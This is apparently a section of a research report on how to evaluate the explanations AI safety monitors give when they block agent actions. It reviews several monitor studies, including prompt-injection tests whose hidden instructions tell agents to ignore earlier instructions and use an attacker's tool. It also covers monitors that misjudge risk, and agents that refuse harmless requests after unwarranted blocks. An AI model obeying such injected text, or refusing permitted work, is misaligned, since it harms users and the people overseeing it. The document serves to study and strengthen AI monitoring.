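Model judges can also be too strict. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that look at an image, predict whether people would find it persuasive and explain why. A model might predict that a picture of a kitchen with a coffee machine would persuade people to make coffee at home. The researchers used one model judge to check whether the prediction followed from the explanation, and another to check whether the image supported the explanation.

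GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) of 99.6% on the first task. It was poor at checking explanations against the image, where its kappa with the majority judgment of three people was 0.145. After Lee and colleagues studied the errors, rewrote the instructions, added five worked examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra, kappa rose to 0.418, which is still only moderate agreement.

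Lee and colleagues then looked at another 300 explanations. In 78.6% of the cases where the judge disagreed with most people, the judge rejected an explanation that they accepted. People accepted 96.4% of the explanations the judge accepted, so Lee and colleagues suggest using the judge to screen explanations. How good the 96.4% figure is depends on how many explanations people accept overall. If they accepted 90%, a judge that chose at random would reach 90% too. A strict judge could help a developer collect good explanations to train a monitor on, but it would make the monitor's average explanation look worse than it is.

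Questions about a monitor's text probably split into easy and hard ones in the same way. A judge can tell from the message alone whether "the deletion falls outside the request" is a reason to block the deletion. To tell whether the claim is true, the judge has to interpret the conversation and the command, and its grades on this question need checking against people's. Judges can be too generous or too strict, so a developer has to measure the bias separately for each criterion.

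A language model can also take the place of the person who uses an explanation. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 38 people to decide which of two species an iris belonged to, based on its measurements. Participants sometimes got no explanation, and sometimes got one that showed either which measurements had influenced a classifier or similar flowers with the classifier's answers. They also rated each explanation on five statements about qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-4o and a Mistral model, 38 times each.

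People and both models rated the two kinds of explanation clearly differently from no explanation. But people rated the two kinds about equally, while GPT-4o's ratings of them differed significantly on all five statements. The accuracy results are more worrying, because having an explanation affected people's accuracy but not GPT-4o's. Someone who tested the explanations only on GPT-4o would have concluded that they didn't affect decisions.

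GPT-4o may not have needed the explanations, because the task included the average measurements for each species. Wang and colleagues conclude that model judges aren't ready to replace people. GPT-4o is old now, but a stronger model might need the explanations even less, which would make it a worse stand-in for people who do need them.

Running a model 38 times is also very different from asking 38 people. The researchers used an F statistic, which compares the differences between explanations with the variation among raters. It was above 5,000 on every statement for GPT-4o, but between about 22 and 29 for people. GPT-4o's F values were so high because its answers hardly varied from one run to the next, so they are strong evidence only of how GPT-4o rates the explanations.

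### Correcting a model judge with 200 human ratings

A biased judge can still be useful if a developer measures the bias. Suppose a model judge grades 2,000 of a monitor's explanations and passes 90%. People and the judge both grade another 200, chosen at random from the same monitor's blocks. People pass 70% of these and the judge passes 90%, so the judge is 20 points too generous. The developer adds the average gap between people and judge to the judge's average on the large set:

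corrected pass rate = 0.90 + (0.70 − 0.90) = 0.70

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Here it gives 70%, the same as the human ratings alone. If the judge had passed 93% of the 2,000 explanations and 90% of the 200, the corrected rate would be 73%, because the 200 would seem slightly worse than the rest.

The reason to use the correction is that it can give a more precise estimate than the human ratings alone. Whether it does depends on how often people and the judge disagree. With only the 200 human ratings, the variance of the estimated pass rate is

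0.7 × 0.3 / 200 = 0.00105

which gives a margin of error of about 6.4 points. For the corrected estimate, each of the 200 explanations gets a gap of −1 if only the judge passes it, +1 if only people pass it, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on a share d of the explanations, the average squared gap is d. The average gap is −0.2, so the variance of the gaps is d − 0.2², or d − 0.04. The corrected estimate therefore has a variance of

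(d − 0.04) / 200 + (0.9 × 0.1) / 2,000

The last term, the sampling error in the judge's average on the large set, is small. The total is below 0.00105 only if d is below about 0.24, so the correction is worth making only if people and the judge disagree on fewer than about 24% of the explanations.

They must also disagree on at least 20%, since their pass rates differ by 20 points. The judge therefore helps only within a narrow range.

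| Disagreement | Only the judge passes | Only people pass | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% | ±5.7 points |
| 24% | 22% | 2% | ±6.3 points |
| 34% | 27% | 7% | ±7.7 points |
| Human ratings alone | – | – | ±6.4 points |

The 34% row shows the result if the judge's grades were unrelated to people's. Adding 2,000 such grades makes the estimate worse. Even in the best case, with 20% disagreement, 2,000 grades improve it only as much as about 50 extra human ratings would. If a better judge passed 72% and disagreed with people on only 6%, the margin would be ±3.9 points, about the same as with 525 human ratings.

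With the judges in Porbeck and colleagues' study, the correction would have widened the margin of error on brevity no matter how many explanations they graded, because the variance of the gaps between their grades and the human grades is about 0.32, while the variance of the human grades is 0.24. The correction would also have widened the margin of error on the other three criteria.

A developer can avoid this loss by giving the judge less weight:

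estimate = human average + w × (judge's average on the 2,000 − judge's average on the 200)

Setting w = 1 applies the full correction, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. At 24% disagreement, the best weight is about one half, which reduces the margin to ±6.0 points. If the judge's grades are unrelated to people's, the best weight is zero.

The correction fixes only the average. It doesn't identify which of the 2,000 explanations are bad, and it repeats any mistakes the human raters made. If the raters saw only the monitor's messages and not the full cases, the result is a precise estimate of how many explanations sound right, which may differ from how many are right.

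The judge's bias may also differ between warranted and unwarranted blocks. For example, it might score explanations 10 points too high for warranted blocks and 60 points too high for unwarranted ones. If 80% of blocks are warranted, the average overestimate is 20 points. If a new version of the monitor raises that share to 90%, the average overestimate falls to 15. A developer who still subtracts 20 points will underrate the new version by five points and might therefore reject an improvement. Each new version needs its own human ratings, preferably with separate results for warranted and unwarranted blocks.

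## Using the agent's next action as a score

After a block, the agent usually acts again, and developers can use its next action as another automatic score. If the agent reads the message about the backups, clears the build cache instead and finishes the release, the message seems to have worked. Developers don't need to compare the text with a reference or rely on a model to judge it.

There is a strong case for using the agent's next action to score how well a message serves the agent. The agent is often the message's only reader, and much of the message's purpose is to help it continue safely, so the score measures that goal directly. A script can also easily check whether the backups still exist and whether the new version fits on the disk.

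The agent receives the block, a second attempt and the explanation together, so a safe next action may not be due to the explanation. Suppose the agent can free space by deleting either backups or the build cache, and it tries the backups first. If the monitor blocks this without explanation, the agent may simply try the build cache. That action is safe and completes the task, so an explanation given with the block would get a perfect score even if it falsely claimed that the backup directory held the live customer database.

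### TRIAD's three verdicts

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, which depends on the agent acting on the monitor's text. The monitor, Tri-Guard, reads the user's request, the history, the available tools and the agent's planned action. It then writes a short analysis and returns one of three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the action run. "Refuse" ends the task, and the agent has to explain in plain text why it can't comply. "Update" sends the analysis to the agent, which then proposes a new action for Tri-Guard to check in the same way. After three updates without a "proceed", the run ends.

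Tri-Guard's instructions also tell it to suggest an alternative when the task can still be completed safely. An update can therefore contain both an explanation and a suggested revision.

The "update" verdict is meant for tasks that are only partly dangerous. Sun and colleagues mainly tested it on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads. In their tests, the hidden instructions were to ignore earlier instructions and use only the attacker's tool. Refusing the whole task would stop such an attack but would also block the user's legitimate work.

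The tests combined 51 ordinary tasks with 40 attacks, some in the request itself and others in the output of a tool. On average across four agents, attacks succeeded 74.45% of the time without a monitor and 10.42% of the time with TRIAD. The agents completed the user's original task in 28.45% of runs without a monitor and 68.60% with TRIAD.

Much of this improvement came from agents that were easy to fool. When the attack was in a tool's output, TRIAD raised the share of original tasks that Qwen3-32B completed from 1.6% to 61.6%. GPT-5.1's share rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%.

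An agent can also score well on these tests by always obeying the monitor, because the injected instruction is always harmful. In a separate test with harmless requests, the four agents refused between 0% and 4% without a monitor and between 12.5% and 19.3% with TRIAD, so they had evidently gone along with some unwarranted blocks. Researchers who score only the response to attacks would miss these mistakes.

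### Why changing the monitor doesn't test its text

Sun and colleagues also put other monitors into TRIAD, with Qwen3-32B as the agent. With TS-Guard, the monitor from ToolSafe, the agent completed about 1% of the original tasks, compared with about 61% with Tri-Guard. This difference does not by itself show that Tri-Guard writes much better feedback.

But the two monitors differ in more than their text. TS-Guard wasn't trained to give TRIAD's three verdicts, so the system put TS-Guard's output into a different template. That template let the agent choose between refusing the task and revising the action, while Tri-Guard's "update" template contains an instruction to revise. The agent refused about 92% of the tasks with TS-Guard and about 23% with Tri-Guard. The monitors may also have flagged different actions.

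Comparing Tri-Guard with the same model before its special training is fairer, because both versions use the three verdicts. Averaged over the four agents and both kinds of attack, the results were:

| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

Training more than doubled task completion, but it also changed the verdicts. Sun and colleagues report that the untrained version often answered an injected plan with "refuse" where Tri-Guard answered with "update". After a "refuse", the agent cannot use any more tools, so no explanation can help it finish the task. The whole gain in completion could therefore have come from letting the agent continue more often rather than from better explanations.

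How quickly agents resolve an update is also inconclusive, because an agent can resolve one by giving up as well as by fixing the problem. After 93.4% of 1,885 updates, the agent's next attempt got a different verdict, but this figure counts both "proceed" and "refuse".

### A full message or only a rating

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the monitor's text. Its monitor, TS-Guard, writes a brief analysis and answers three questions: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is connected to an injected instruction, and how safe the action is. ToolSafe passes the answers to the agent and lets it continue.

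The first comparison was with a system that stops the task as soon as the monitor detects a problem. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, GPT-4o completed 20.8% of users' tasks with that system and 42.8% when it got feedback instead. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both cases. This is a good argument for letting the agent continue, but the agent got the feedback text and a second attempt together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The system that stopped the task also had an extra filter for incoming text.

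The more useful test gave a Qwen agent either TS-Guard's full output or only its safety rating for the action.

| What the agent received | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no monitor) | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

The rating alone accounted for about three quarters of the fall in successful attacks but barely changed the number of completed tasks. Almost all of the improvement in completed tasks came with the full output. This is fairly good evidence that an agent benefits from more than the rating.

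This result isn't yet evidence that the explanation helped, because the full output also adds two answers to the rating. The short label "connected to an injected instruction" might have been enough to send the agent back to its task, without any analysis. The full output is also longer, and a longer warning might make an agent more careful regardless of its content. To rule out an effect of length, researchers need to give the agent text of a similar length that has nothing to do with the action.

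### Irrelevant and inverted feedback

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used the agent's next action to score monitors that predict an action's consequences. The monitor also judges the risk, and a gate then runs or blocks the action. After a block, the agent reads the prediction and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

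Zhao and colleagues kept this loop and altered the feedback in five ways. The table applies their alterations to the backups.

| Alteration | What the agent would read | Risk judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | No explanation, risk score, policy or advice | Kept |
| Irrelevant | "The server contains several directories." | Kept |
| Filler | Text as long as the explanation that assesses nothing | Kept |
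| Corrupt | The explanation and advice with the key words garbled | Kept |
| Full inversion | The opposite assessment, with advice to match | Reversed |

The gate reads the feedback after the alteration, so full inversion changes the verdicts as well as the text. The gate would then let the agent delete the backups but block it from listing a directory. Corrupt feedback keeps both the judgment and the numerical risk score, so it should not change the verdicts. The other three alterations keep the judgment but remove the score. In at least one run, the gate compared that score with a threshold, so removing it may have changed some verdicts.

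These results are for Qwen3.5-27B on a set of office-style tasks. Both scores are out of 100. The safety score falls when the agent uses tools or information it shouldn't, and the completion score gives credit for partly finished work.

| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Full inversion | 90.1 | 13.7 |
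| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent scored 3.46 points higher on safety with irrelevant text than with the normal explanation. The difference may be partly noise, because Zhao and colleagues report three baselines for this agent without a monitor, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. But even if irrelevant text is only as good as the normal explanation, the safety score can't show that the explanation was useful.

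Task completion fell by 10.49 points, which is much harder to attribute to noise. The real feedback apparently helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. Since the alteration also removed the monitor's advice, it's unclear whether the explanation or the advice helped.

Full inversion got the highest safety score by stopping nearly all the work. Most actions in an ordinary task are presumably harmless, so a reversed gate blocks most of them and leaves the agent few chances to break rules. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, full inversion scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion.

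Results from the other agents also show that the content can matter. Empty, irrelevant and corrupt feedback made GLM-5.3-Flash safer than normal feedback did, but lowered its completion score. Irrelevant text had a similar effect on Qwen. The same three alterations made Gemini worse on both scores. So an explanation may help one agent behave safely but not another, and a safe outcome doesn't show that the explanation was correct, relevant or even readable.

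In the last row of the table, the monitor ran the action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This feedback was accurate, but it made the agent no safer than an ordinary prediction did, because the agent could still make a different mistake later.

One run in a simulated kitchen shows how this can happen with a suggested revision. The agent wanted to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The monitor blocked it and suggested switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the monitor gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below its blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on. Someone who scored only the agent's next action after the block would have recorded a success, because the agent had tried to follow the monitor's suggestion.

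### Advice without a block

A check's power to block the agent's actions may cause much of what looks like the effect of feedback. Researchers can test this by running the same checks with and without that power. *EVIACT* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with an agent that repairs software bugs.

EviACT has three checks. The first uses the error log to pick out the code most likely to contain the bug and restricts the agent to that code. The second rejects any patch that doesn't compile. The third requires the patch to pass the tests for the bug before the system runs the rest of the tests. In the advisory version, the agent saw the results of all three checks but could ignore them.

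On 300 bugs, the agent fixed about 68.3% with no checks, 72.7% with advisory checks and 81.0% with enforced ones. Advice added about 4.4 points. Enforcement added another 8.3 (95% interval 5.7 to 11.1), roughly two thirds of the total gain of 12.7 points.

That split depends on the order in which the parts were added. Meng and colleagues didn't test enforcement without messages, so they can't say how much blocking achieves alone. A block may work mainly because it makes the agent read the compiler's error, in which case the text contributes more than 4.4 points.

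Program repair is also an easier setting than safety monitoring. A compiler error nearly always describes a real fault correctly, and the tests show whether the repair worked. If a monitor overlooks the user's approval of an action, it will enforce its mistake, and the agent will have no test to show that the monitor is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues' results on the office tasks also suggest that blocking actions improves safety more than giving agents advice. When agents could ask for a prediction and were free to ignore it, the safety score changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 points compared with no monitor, depending on the agent. When the gate could block actions, the score rose by between 2.7 and 10.1 points. The comparison puts advice at a slight disadvantage, since the agents asked for it in fewer than half of the runs. Similarly, in the earlier RAIL Guard result, letting agents revise their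 plans after a block added little to blocking alone.

### Five messages for the same block

Researchers have to hold the verdicts fixed to isolate the effect of the text. They could collect blocked actions and save the system's state just before each one. They would then restore each state five times, block the same action each time and give the agent a different message. The table shows the messages for the backups, with invented results for 100 blocked actions.

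| Message | Example | Safe and finished | Safe but unfinished | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent block | None, and the command doesn't run | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Generic hint | "Blocked. Try something safer." | 38 | 54 | 8 |
| Shuffled explanation | "This email would reveal a password." | 37 | 57 | 6 |
| Actual explanation | "The deletion is outside the request and nobody could undo it." | 52 | 42 | 6 |
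| Explanation and revision | The same, plus "Clear the build cache instead." | 66 | 28 | 6 |

The shuffled explanation comes from another block, so it has the right style and about the right length but the wrong content. In this example, it leads to as many safe outcomes as the actual explanation, but agents with the actual explanation finish 15 more tasks safely, and the revision adds another 14. Researchers who looked only at safety would wrongly conclude that the content made no difference.

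A shuffled explanation isn't quite neutral, because it can lead the agent to try to fix a problem that doesn't exist, so the test should also include the generic hint. If the actual explanation beat the shuffled one but not the hint, the most likely reason would be that wrong explanations do harm, not that right ones help. A harder version of the test would take the shuffled explanation from another blocked deletion, so that the agent couldn't easily tell it was misplaced.

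Each block appears with every message, so researchers can compare the messages block by block. Suppose the agent finishes safely only with the actual explanation for 22 blocks and only with the shuffled one for 7. The difference is 15 points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(22 + 7 − 15²/100) / 100 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. With 400 blocks, the margin would halve. Unlike engineers, agents can repeat a task as often as the budget allows, so a test of this size is realistic.

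Researchers can easily hold the monitor's first verdict constant, but later verdicts are harder to control because the agent's actions depend on the message it received. The cleanest comparison therefore stops at the next action. To follow the whole task, researchers should keep the monitor unchanged and hide the test messages from it, since a monitor that reads its own earlier explanation may judge the next action differently. They should then use an independent check, such as trying to restore a backup, to determine whether the outcome was safe. Otherwise a revision could count as a success just because it led to an unsafe action that the monitor failed to detect.

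The test also needs unwarranted blocks, because an agent that always yields to the monitor would score very well on warranted blocks alone. If the user has already approved the deletion, the best next action is to point to the approval or ask the user, even if clearing the build cache would be safe.

The closest existing experiment is in *MetaPermit* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents. The researchers kept the policy fixed and reran 70 attack cases with silent denials, a generic "tool call denied" message, and structured feedback that named the condition the action failed. They report that structured feedback helped the agent recover and didn't weaken security. The generic message did little for task completion. After a denial, the agent finished the user's task in 32.5% of cases with the generic message and 34.9% with silence. It was denied at least once more in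 70% of cases with the generic message and 77% with silence.

This comes close to the right design, and so does Sankar and colleagues' comparison of bare denials with rule names and hints. But neither included a shuffled explanation, so an agent might have done as well with any detailed message. All of the MetaPermit cases were also attacks, so none involved a user whose legitimate action was blocked by mistake.

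### Why the result doesn't carry over to people

Even if the five-message test clearly showed that the actual explanation helps agents finish many more tasks, it wouldn't show that the explanation helps a reviewer. The agent needs another action to try, while the reviewer has to decide whether the monitor was right. TRIAD's template includes an instruction to treat the feedback as "authoritative", which makes sense if the aim is to keep a misled agent on its task. But a reviewer who followed that instruction would uphold every unwarranted block.

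The user and the agent also know different things. If a message reads "the user has not approved this deletion", the agent can do little except stop and ask, which an automatic test may count as an unfinished task. The user, however, can answer in seconds. Scoring by the agent's next action could therefore give one of the lowest scores to the message that helps the user most.

A message's length matters much less for an agent than for a human analyst. Tri-Guard can write up to 512 tokens at each check, or about 380 words, which is more than an analyst could read in one minute. Seeing similar messages over three months also doesn't make the agent less responsive, unless its developers choose to keep the earlier messages in its history.

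People and agents may react differently to bad explanations too. Qwen became no less safe when the feedback it received was about something unrelated. A person given the same text would probably notice that it made no sense and trust the monitor less, perhaps even the next time it was right. But a fluent, relevant explanation that is false could fool both the person and the agent.

A suggested revision will fail, no matter who accepts it, if the agent has no permission to carry it out or if it frees too little space. Running suggested revisions in a copy of the system can catch these faults before anyone reviews the revisions, but it can't show whether a reviewer would have noticed them.
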